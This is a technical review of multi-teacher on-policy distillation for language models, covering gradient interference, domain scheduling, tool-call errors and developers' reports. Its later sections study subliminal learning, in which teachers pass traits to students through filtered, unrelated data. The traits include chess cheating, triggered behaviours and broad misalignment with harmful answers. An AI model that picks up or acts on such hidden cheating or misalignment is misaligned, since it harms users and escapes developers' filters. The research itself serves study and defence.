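How the losses are averaged explains only a little of the disagreement with Open-MOPD. Li and colleagues average within each answer first, which gives short answers more influence. When they averaged over tokens instead, as Gao and colleagues do, instruction following still supplied 88% of the gradient.

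The more important difference is probably what each team measured. Gao and colleagues estimated a domain's influence by multiplying its token share by the average size of its feedback, but feedback from different tokens can cancel out. Suppose 10,000 mathematics tokens each push the weights by 0.05 in random directions, while 100 instruction-following tokens each push by 0.2 in the same direction. The mathematics pushes mostly cancel and add up to about 5, while the instruction-following pushes add up to 20. Instruction following then has 1% of the tokens, 4% of the total feedback by size and 80% of the combined push. This invented example shows how both findings could be true of the same training run.

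The two teams also used different specialists. Gao and colleagues' feedback combined 16 tokens at each position, which should make it less noisy than Li and colleagues' single-token feedback. Giving instruction following more weight helped in the Open-MOPD experiment, where it lagged furthest behind, but giving it less weight helped in the DN-MOPD experiment, where the student had learned little mathematics. A developer would therefore need to measure each domain's gradient and progress, since relying on token counts alone could lead to the wrong correction.

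DN-MOPD raised the average score from 58.4 to 59.6 for the largest student, from 50.3 to 52.5 for the middle one and from 26.6 to 29.0 for the smallest. Reducing only the instruction-following feedback achieved 80% of the gain for the middle student and 93% for the smallest. For the two larger students, fixed multipliers worked about as well as recalculating them for every batch. Training on the specialists' recorded answers scored higher than DN-MOPD at every size (62.6, 55.9 and 32.9), although it also used longer answers. Merging with scaled task vectors also beat DN-MOPD at every size. Li and colleagues also report that DN-MOPD gave no clear gain in an earlier experiment with a different model and setup.

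Changing how often a domain's prompts appear also changes its influence. *D³-MOPD* does this during training, using the reverse KL that MOPD already calculates. A separate program tracks how far the student is from each specialist and how quickly that distance is shrinking. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it multiplies the two and applies a softmax to the products to set each domain's share of the prompts. If the products for three domains were 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. A minimum share prevents any domain from disappearing. Each prompt still has one fixed teacher, as *Janus-MOPD* (2026) points out.

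This schedule gives fewer prompts to domains the student has already learned and to those where it has stopped improving. With a 35-billion-parameter student and four specialists, the schedule closed 97% of the average gap to the specialists, compared with 63% for a fixed mixture. It reached the fixed mixture's best score in about a third as many steps. It closed much less of the gap with Liang and colleagues' more distant specialists, though still more than plain MOPD. One weakness is that KL measures any difference in probabilities, so a domain could receive extra prompts just because its specialist has an unusual writing style.

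### When one domain's update damages another

Gao and colleagues also tested whether disagreements between the specialists explained the student's poor results. They had all three specialists score the student's answers, then measured the difference between the highest and lowest log-probabilities the specialists gave each token. The average difference was 0.126 nats. Only 0.62% of tokens had a difference above 1 nat, which means one specialist gave the token more than about 2.7 times the probability another did.

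Removing the tokens where the specialists differed most from the loss lowered the student's score by 0.52 points for the top 1% of these tokens, 0.73 points for the top 5% and 0.75 points for the top 20%. In another test, averaging the specialists' log-probabilities wherever they differed by 1 nat or less lowered the score by 0.83 points. The differences between specialists probably include much of what each one learned, so removing them also removes useful training.

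These results don't rule out interference in the shared weights, which can occur even when the specialists agree about every token. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) treats such interference as a central problem. Its method adjusts the gradients and gives less weight to supervision where the specialists conflict. The resulting model had the best average among distilled models across mathematics, medicine and code. This contrasts with Gao and colleagues' results, possibly because the methods and domains differ.

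*UP-MOPD* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) checks each update for damage before applying it. If g_d is the gradient of domain d's loss and Δ is the proposed change to the weights, the loss should change by about g_d · Δ. A positive value means the update will probably make the model worse in that domain.

Earlier methods adjusted the gradient instead, but this isn't always enough, because AdamW, a common training algorithm, then rescales the step for each weight and includes momentum from earlier steps. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two weights, where the gradients are (2, −1) for domain 1 and (0, 3) for domain 2. Their average is (1, 1), and a step of (−1, −1) lowers both losses. If the algorithm shrinks the step for the first weight to a tenth, the update becomes (−0.1, −1). The predicted change in domain 1's loss is then 2 × (−0.1) + (−1) × (−1) = +0.8, so the loss rises.

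UP-MOPD replaces the proposed update Δ_0 with the closest one that does no predicted damage. It minimises

‖Δ − Δ_0‖², subject to g_d · Δ ≤ 0 for every domain d.

In the example, this gives (−0.42, −0.84). The predicted change is then 0 for domain 1 and −2.52 for domain 2.

In the main test, a 4-billion-parameter model learned from a medical specialist, while a frozen copy of the original model supervised it on mathematics prompts. Plain MOPD averaged 59.13 over eight benchmarks, and UP-MOPD averaged 60.03. Adjusting the gradient gave 59.00, and skipping every harmful update gave 59.15. Most of UP-MOPD's gain over plain MOPD came from instruction following and two other benchmarks. Instruction following fell from 86.9 to 77.9 under plain MOPD but only to 80.9 under UP-MOPD. Neither teacher supervised prompts for that skill, so protecting one domain may also protect related abilities.

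With Gao and colleagues' public specialists, UP-MOPD scored 32.7 and Open-MOPD 30.9. But the constraint applies only to the current batch and relies on a linear approximation, so small amounts of damage could still build up over a long run. It also requires a separate gradient for each domain, and Zhu and colleagues tested it with at most three teachers. *PMOPD* (2026) tries to protect earlier learning for longer. It found that each task's updates settle early into a small set of directions that overlap little with those of other tasks, so it stores these directions and limits later changes along them.

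### Calling a tool or answering directly

*Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) uses two teachers trained from the same 9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on 15,419 examples that end with a call to a tool, such as a flight search, and the other on 15,245 examples that end with a direct answer. The student learned from the first teacher on tool-call examples and from the second on direct-answer examples. The student wrote the training text itself about 80% of the time, and the rest came from the examples.

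The researchers measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence from each model's probabilities to the midpoint between them. They then tested the student at 4,000 points in held-out conversations. Half of the points required a tool and half a direct answer.

The distilled student made 91.4% of the required tool calls, up from 68.5% for the original model. But it also called a tool in 13.7% of the cases that required a direct answer, up from 7.2%. A single model trained on both types of example without distillation made 75.5% of the required calls and called a tool in 4.9% of the direct-answer cases. The distilled student had moved towards the tool teacher's habit of calling tools, even in cases where the other teacher supervised it.

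The tool teacher had no obvious advantage in the training totals, since its examples supplied 0.87 times as many tokens as the other teacher's and had 0.88 times the average divergence per token. Shen and colleagues suggest that a few tokens have unusual "behavior leverage". The marker that opens a tool call determines what follows, while a typical word in a direct answer affects little beyond its own sentence. On examples that required a direct answer, the student gave this marker an average probability of 0.164.

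The first remedy, Soft Clamp, limits the effect of tokens whose divergence is more than three times the batch average. If the average is 0.02, the limit is 0.06, and the gradient of a token with a divergence of 0.30 shrinks to a fifth of its size. Soft Clamp reduced unnecessary calls from 13.7% to 9.0%, but required calls also fell, from 91.4% to 87.5%.

A revised version of the paper identifies a more specific cause. The loss used only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. These covered 99.99% of the answering teacher's probability but usually left out the tool-call marker, which had a very low probability under that teacher. When the student was about to call a tool unnecessarily, the loss therefore left out the most important correction. The loss still included the tool teacher's high probability for the marker, which was among that teacher's 32 most likely tokens.

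To test this explanation, the researchers put the marker back into the loss wherever the answering teacher supervised. They also tried adding an unrelated token with a similar probability and using the likely tokens of both teacher and student. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Unnecessary calls (%) | Required calls made (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 14.2 | 91.5 |
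| Soft Clamp | 9.0 | 86.5 |
| Teacher's and student's likely tokens | 7.4 | 87.0 |
| Tool-call marker restored | 3.7 | 79.1 |

Adding the unrelated token left unnecessary calls at 13.3%, so the marker itself seems to matter, not just the number of tokens in the loss. The apparent conflict between teachers was therefore partly a fault in the loss, which had left out one teacher's signal against unnecessary calls. Pooling the remaining tokens into one extra token, as Liang and colleagues do, might also have reduced the problem. With a Llama model, including the student's likely tokens in the loss reduced unnecessary calls from 28.8% to 11.1%, but required calls also fell, from 97.3% to 91.2%.

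Soft Clamp barely improved the student's ability to distinguish the two kinds of case. It mostly made the student less likely to call tools overall. Shen and colleagues reduced mistaken first tokens almost as much without further training by lowering the marker's score when running the finished model, though the model then missed slightly more of the required calls.

Soft Clamp and including the student's likely tokens in the loss both reduced repetitive loops of tool calls, but neither made the student better at longer tasks. With plain distillation, the student completed 7.0% of multi-turn test conversations without a tool-use error. This fell to 6.2% with Soft Clamp and 4.1% when the loss included the student's likely tokens.

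### Choosing which errors to accept

Which of these students is best depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If an unnecessary call costs ρ times as much as a missed one, Shen and colleagues calculate the average cost as

(ρ × unnecessary-call rate + missed-call rate) / (ρ + 1).

If both errors count equally, this gives 11.4% for plain distillation and 10.2% for the version that includes the student's likely tokens. If a missed call counts four times as much as an unnecessary one, the results are 9.6% and 11.9%, so plain distillation is better. The two methods are equal when an unnecessary call counts about two-thirds as much as a missed one. Whoever deploys the model has to choose the ratio, since buying a ticket twice is much worse than looking up a flight twice.

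Most of the other experiments avoid this choice by averaging benchmark scores across domains, usually with equal weights. A method that improves the average has balanced the specialists' skills better, but the equal weights are a convention. Researchers can use an answer key to check which specialist is right about a chemistry question. But when a medical specialist would refuse a request and a general one would help, no answer key can determine how cautious the model should be. Neither can a specialist's token share, the spread of its feedback or its distance from the checkpoint.

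## What developers report from deployed models

The students in the controlled comparisons had at most 35 billion parameters. In 2026, several developers reported using multi-teacher on-policy distillation on released models with 120 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their technical reports are good evidence that the method works at this scale, but weaker evidence of how much the distillation contributed, because most compare the finished model with other companies' models and not with the specialists it was distilled from.

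### MiMo-V2-Flash

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) is an exception because it lists scores for the student before distillation, the best teacher on each test and the combined model. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Its specialists covered search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Ma and colleagues later published a second table for the model, adding an instruction-following test called IFBench. The recovery rates below are calculated from the two tables.

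| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Combined model | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| Mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
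| Telephone support (τ²-Bench Telecom) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 84% |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

The combined model scored higher than its best teacher on five of the eight tests, though sometimes by very little. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a lead of 0.2 points there is worth far less than one problem.

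The student did worst in web research, where it kept about a third of the teacher's gain. That teacher was the only one in the table trained on examples instead of by reinforcement learning. Among Kim and colleagues' specialists, the ones trained on examples also passed on the least. But web research also requires long series of actions, which could explain this one result instead.

On five more tests, no specialist beat the student, and the technical report lists the student itself as the best teacher. Scores changed by less than a point on the three tests that measure knowledge and reasoning. The other two tests come from Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares answers to open-ended requests. The score on difficult prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1, while the score for creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Distillation can evidently change how a model writes even when none of the teachers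 writes better than it does.

Each table omits tests on which the combined model scored below its teacher. The technical report leaves out IFBench, where the model ended 2.2 points lower. Ma and colleagues leave out web research and creative writing, where it lost 6.3 and 3.9 points, and describe the two losses in their table as modest. The technical report also states that MOPD "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains", but its own web research score contradicts this. Readers can see these omissions only because Xiaomi published two tables, and when a developer publishes just one, they cannot tell which tests are missing.

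It is also hard to tell how the student overtook its teachers, because by default Xiaomi adds a task reward to the distillation signal. The total signal for a token is

ln(p / q) + αA,

where ln(p / q) is the usual distillation signal. A depends on how well the whole answer did, usually in comparison with the student's other attempts at the same prompt, and α sets the strength of this reward. If the distillation signal is +0.92 and α is 0.5 (invented values), the total is +1.42 in a good answer where A is 1, and +0.42 in a bad one where A is −1. The reward can therefore teach the student something that the specialist doesn't know. A graph in the report compares training with and without the reward on one mathematics test and one programming test, but the table of final scores has no such breakdown.

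### How the recipes differ

Developers have used quite different numbers of specialists. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The online overview *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the same figure for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Korean company Upstage used twelve for Solar Open 2, and Motif Technologies used seven for Motif 3. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five for a coding model, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes four for a model that does engineering work.

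A specialist can cover more than one subject. Motif had automatic graders for 13 domains, but some graders were much slower than others, and rewards varied more in some domains than in others. The company grouped related domains into six reinforcement learning runs for this reason, and each run produced one specialist. It trained a seventh specialist, for software engineering, on examples of successful work.

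The student's starting point varies too. Motif 3's student starts from the same general checkpoint as all seven specialists, as in Ma and colleagues' recipe. Upstage adds a round of reinforcement learning on many subjects before it trains its specialists, so they build on a stronger generalist. Kuaishou first trains the student on answers that the specialists wrote, which brings it closer to them before on-policy training begins.

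Xiaomi, Upstage, Motif, Kuaishou and the developers of Micius-Flash all send each answer to a single specialist, chosen by domain or type of task. They agree much less about scoring:

| Model | Specialists | Tokens scored at each position | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Six areas | The one the student wrote | Reverse KL |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Whole vocabulary | Reverse KL |
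| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Whole vocabulary | Reverse KL |
| Motif 3 | 7 | The one the student wrote | Reverse KL |
| Micius-Flash | 4 | Teacher's top 32, with the rest pooled | Forward KL |

The developers of Micius-Flash chose forward KL, which had the lowest recovery rate of the losses Liang and colleagues tested. Comparing the finished models can't show which loss is better, because the models also differ in size, training data and specialists.

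Developers also disagree about whether to include the task reward. Upstage and Motif both leave it out. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* explains that the usual kind of reward requires several attempts at each prompt, whereas distillation requires only one. With a budget of 8,000 answers, for example, a developer could cover 1,000 prompts with eight attempts each or 8,000 prompts with one. Upstage also argues that the specialists have already learned from these rewards, and that a student can't learn to exploit a faulty grader if there is no grader. The student could still copy a specialist that had learned to do so. Without the reward, the student is also less likely to surpass its teachers, a disadvantage Upstage accepts.

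*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts distillation in the middle of training, though it is usually one of the last stages. NVIDIA trained this model by reinforcement learning on one area after another. After the stages for instruction following and for a mixture of tool use, science and answer formats, a distillation stage restores skills that the model has lost. The teachers are earlier checkpoints from the same run, each saved when the model was still good at the skill it teaches. Training then continues with human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, the developers of GLM-5 also used an earlier checkpoint as a teacher, but at the end of training.

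NVIDIA doesn't use the method for every model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models released together. The larger one, with 120 billion parameters, learned from specialists in video, in using tools with images, and in alignment. The smaller one, a text model with 30 billion parameters, had simpler training that skipped this stage. Both had earlier gone through ordinary distillation, each learning from a single larger Nemotron model over 1 trillion tokens of text.

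### Running a dozen large teachers

According to Upstage's report, scoring a batch takes the same amount of computation with two teachers as with twelve, because each answer goes to only one teacher. TrustMOPD and ExpertAlign don't have this advantage because they query every specialist.

Memory is the harder problem, especially when the developer scores the whole vocabulary. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so the teacher's scores for a 10,000-token answer take about 7.9 gigabytes at four bytes each. Upstage avoids storing them by keeping only the output of the teacher's last internal layer, which has 4,096 numbers per position. This takes 48 times less space, about 0.16 gigabytes for the same answer. The training program then uses the weights of the teacher's output layer to recalculate the exact scores for a small group of positions at a time.

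*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same trick. DeepSeek also keeps the teachers' weights in central storage and loads them only when needed. It sorts the answers by teacher, so it loads each teacher's final weights only once per batch. DeepSeek designed the system for a practically unlimited number of teachers, each with up to trillions of parameters. Upstage keeps one teacher on its processors at a time and copies of all twelve in ordinary memory, which requires some extra machines. A developer's report is good evidence on a question like this, because the run finished and produced a working model.

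The KAT-Coder report describes unstable training on long tasks in large code repositories, because the student's text gradually moves away from anything the specialist would have written, making the specialist's feedback unreliable. To detect this, Kuaishou measures the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens at each position. It gives positions with low overlap less weight in the loss, and if the overlap stays below a threshold for long enough, it excludes the rest of the answer from training.

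According to the report, this recipe combines five specialists without the severe losses typical of merging their weights. But the report compares KAT-Coder-V2.5 only with models from other developers, such as GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. To support the claim, Kuaishou would have had to merge the same five specialists and compare the result with KAT-Coder-V2.5, ideally also including a jointly trained model that used the same total compute. When Wu and colleagues made this comparison with smaller models, merging recovered slightly more of the specialists' gains than MOPD.

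### Safety and conversational behaviour

Several developers train a specialist for safety alongside the others. Xiaomi trained for safety by having a language model grade answers against written criteria. Solar Open 2 has separate specialists for safety, human preference, instruction following and abstention, which means declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge to do so. NVIDIA had an alignment specialist for Nemotron 3.5 Super. None of KAT-Coder-V2.5's five specialists is for safety. Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned human preferences after distillation so that distillation couldn't dilute them, although three more stages of reinforcement learning followed.

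*Motif 3* gives the most detail about what such a specialist learns. Its abstention teacher receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partly correct one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Ignoring partly correct answers, the model gets a higher average reward by answering than by declining whenever its chance of being right is above one-third. If the reward for declining were 0.6, that threshold would rise to 60%. The developer therefore decides how cautious the model should be when setting this reward, before any distillation.

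Motif's chat teacher covers safety as well as dialogue and instruction following. Much of its training is in responding safely to harmful requests while remaining helpful on harmless ones. It also learns to favor certain answer lengths. In Korean conversations, an acceptable answer earns a reward of 1.5 if it has 512 to 1,023 tokens, 1 if it has 256 to 511 or more than 1,023, and 0.5 if it has fewer than 256.

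When prompts are routed by domain, the student learns each of these tendencies only on the prompts sent to the specialist that has it. A request for malicious software, for example, could be labeled as either programming or safety. The label determines whether the student learns from a specialist trained to write working code or from one trained to refuse such requests.

The published scores are weak evidence of how much of a safety specialist's behaviour the student keeps. The benchmarks listed for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Upstage's Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 include no safety tests. Upstage also ran a blind comparison of Solar Open 2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Judges preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 26.6%. Solar Open 2's lead was widest on alignment, honesty and safety, which Upstage attributes to the model's grasp of Korean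 norms, for example about which requests count as harmful. The comparison is between two companies' finished models, so it doesn't isolate what the safety specialist contributed.

On a test of factual knowledge, Motif 3 answered 30.1% of questions correctly and scored 71.6 for avoiding made-up answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 42.9% correctly but scored only 5.9 for avoiding them. Developers made both models by on-policy distillation from many specialists, so the method alone doesn't determine how readily a model guesses. Motif 3's developers don't report the score of the teacher that specialized in abstention, so the student may have kept nearly all of that teacher's caution or only part of it.

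Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection, divides skills among its experts more simply. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single agentic expert that covers software engineering, mathematics, science, web search, office work and general tool use. Reflection trains for alignment separately and merges the experts by on-policy distillation. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The second rate is needed because a model that refused every request would score 100% on the first.

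Judging what the merging did would require comparing these rates with the experts' rates. As a hypothetical example, suppose the alignment expert refused 95% of harmful requests and complied with 80% of harmless ones. Beam would then have refused harmless requests almost as often as that expert, but lost some of its protection against harmful ones. If the expert's rates were instead 89% and 81%, Beam would have matched them almost exactly.

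## Experiments on traits that pass from one teacher to a student

Researchers can isolate the effect of distillation by giving one teacher a known trait and checking whether its student acquires it. In some of these experiments, the student acquires the trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

### Traits in lists of numbers

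Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) such as "You love owls". They asked this teacher to continue short lists of random numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it often chose the owl.

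The usual control is a student trained on number lists that the same model generated without the owl instruction, since training on numbers might change a model's answers about animals for other reasons. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) counts a trait as transferred only if the student expresses it more than both this control and the original model do.

The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. One of their students named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

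This transfer is also erratic. *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer can depend on the student's system prompt. Their Qwen model originally named the wolf 8.9% of the time. They trained it on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. After training, it named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt.

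A student that shows no sign of the trait may still have trained on data that carry it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that made a set of lists most probable. The prompts they found named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. The search also worked on lists that had not changed the student's preferences. Some of the unaffected models acquired the trait when the researchers trained them differently, for example by adjusting only the vectors that represent input tokens.

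### Why a shared checkpoint helps

The quadratic approximation behind Fisher merging gives a simple version of the explanation. Suppose the student starts at the checkpoint θ_0 and the teacher's weights are θ_0 + Δ, where Δ is small. If the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by about

η F Δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix for the training text. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is η ΔᵀFΔ, which is never negative. So whatever the text is about, the student either moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move. If some weights influence both number lists and answers about animals, training on numbers can change both.

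Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a teacher and student with the same initial weights. In their experiments, traits did not pass between models with different initial weights. For example, a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

The argument assumes that training has changed the teacher's weights slightly, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher that only has a different prompt. A small step towards the teacher may also be too small to change any of the student's answers. The argument shows only that a shared starting point helps, so transfer may still be possible without one.

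### Two explanations of what the student learns

While a network processes text, it computes internal numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it talk about cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns nearly the same vector. They calculate the teacher's vector as

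v_teacher = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt.

The student's vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to its average activations under the neutral prompt.

If this is right, removing the vector should prevent the transfer and adding it should cause the transfer. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had its system prompt. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the student acquired the trait. Reversing the student's change along its own vector after training removed more than half of the effect. The vectors also helped to predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. Four of the vectors could not make the original model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to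 a student.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, ask why a teacher's preference for cats changes the numbers it writes. The link could be meaningful, for example if the teacher writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or it could be an accident of how the network's weights are arranged. Random noise in the weights should obscure a meaningful link but create more accidental ones. The researchers added noise to a model and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in animal preferences became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. They tried only one version of this test and acknowledge that it doesn't prove accidental links drive the effect in ordinary models.

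The two explanations are partly compatible, because Blank and colleagues also think that the numbers carry accidental effects specific to one model. The two teams disagree about what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe froze the student's weights and trained only a single steering vector on the number lists. This reproduced the trait when they had biased the teacher with a steering vector, but not when they had used a system prompt, the case that Blank and colleagues set out to explain. The teams worked mostly with different models, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

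Other results fit neither explanation neatly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56% a closely related one did. If the links were purely accidental, there would be little reason for similar traits to leave similar traces. A developer who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could easily miss these gains in other traits.

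A single vector also seems too simple to explain how skills transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A steering vector tuned for the task matched the student on familiar inputs, at 39%, but explained only 11% on unfamiliar kinds of input, where the student explained 29%.

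Students can also pick up traits more complicated than a favourite animal. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a teacher that cheated at chess wrote number lists, and students trained on them tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers also found that a student can partly acquire a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

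### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Many of these students were trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension, r, is called the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning. If this were true in general, developers who train all the weights would have little reason to worry about subliminal learning.

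Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at intermediate ranks came from using the same learning rate for every rank. Low ranks need higher rates, and when they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 lists, the student named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning, but with 500,000 lists, transfer was strong at every rank they tested and with full fine-tuning. They chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so a developer tuning for something else might see less transfer.

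They suggest that a love of cats is a simple change that helps the student predict all the lists at once. A student with few lists and many trainable weights can memorise the lists instead, but memorising becomes harder with every new list. Training for 40 passes on 10,000 lists affected high-rank students much less than training for two passes on 25,800 different lists. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which used 100,000 lists, the average log-probability of the trait answer rose by 3.87 nats at rank 8 and 3.42 nats at rank 256. Full fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable safeguard when there is plenty of data.

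### Transfer without a shared checkpoint

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which kinds of similarity between teacher and student are necessary for a trait to pass. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in known ways. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal, then wrote lists of numbers that a student trained on. Each student had a control that trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The researchers repeated this with many training settings and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did.

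| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| Different initial weights and training data | 37 | 2.5 |
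| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14 | 2.5 |

All these counts are far above what chance would produce. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 students beat every control, while the count exceeded 229 in only 5% of random reshufflings of the data. Transfer therefore doesn't require the same initial weights, data, size or architecture, but it is usually much stronger when the student and teacher start as the same model.

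Differences in method help reconcile these results with the earlier failures. The earlier tests mostly used larger chat models and counted the animals in their written answers. Tang and colleagues used models without chat training and measured next-token probabilities, which can reveal changes of one or two percentage points. They also searched thousands of runs for unusually successful ones, whereas an average might have shown no effect. In Pythia, many of the strongest transfers between different models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, although weaker effects appeared much earlier.

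Some models are also better teachers than students, or the reverse. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop at different points in pretraining. A failed transfer between two models may therefore reflect a weakness in only one of them.

The models also differ in which features of the numbers carry the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but did not depend on the prompt or the rest of the list. With the random numbers, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, presumably matters more in OLMo.

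### Learning from probabilities

The extra information in a teacher's probabilities can include its traits. In Dubiński and colleagues' task with the random network, the student needed the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens. A student trained on the sampled text alone learned the format of the answers but explained none of the variance.

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation. The student continued passages of ordinary text, and a teacher with a preference for bears gave a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A few hundred different passages produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Among small models of the same size, students whose teacher was built from the same model had no consistent advantage, unlike in the experiments with number lists.

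One reason is that the teacher's probabilities can contain the trait. A teacher that prefers bears can give "bear" a higher probability even where the student's text never mentions an animal. To test this, Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 animal names from the calculation. Transfer fell sharply, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. Almost none remained when the teacher was a smaller Pythia model and the student a larger one. In on-policy distillation, removing every mention of a trait from the training text therefore isn't enough to prevent transfer.

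### Misaligned and aligned teachers

Cloud and colleagues had already found that a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful or untruthful answers, could pass this tendency to a student through numbers, code or worked reasoning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested conditions closer to those in which specialists are combined. Each teacher started from the same checkpoint as the student, as some specialists do, and was then trained on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. This training also made the teacher misaligned on other subjects.

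The students then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the answers to the general questions, the researchers removed any that a judge model classified as misaligned. The table shows how often the students' answers were coherent but misaligned, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Misaligned answers (%) | General questions | Mathematics problems |
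|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Matching full probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5 | 31.8 |

By the recovery-rate formula, on-policy distillation with single-token scoring passed on 79% of the teachers' increase in misalignment when training used general questions and 23% when it used mathematics. In a related test with a different model, the researchers removed misaligned answers from the student's own text during on-policy training. This discarded 15% to 20% of the answers but didn't reduce the final misalignment.

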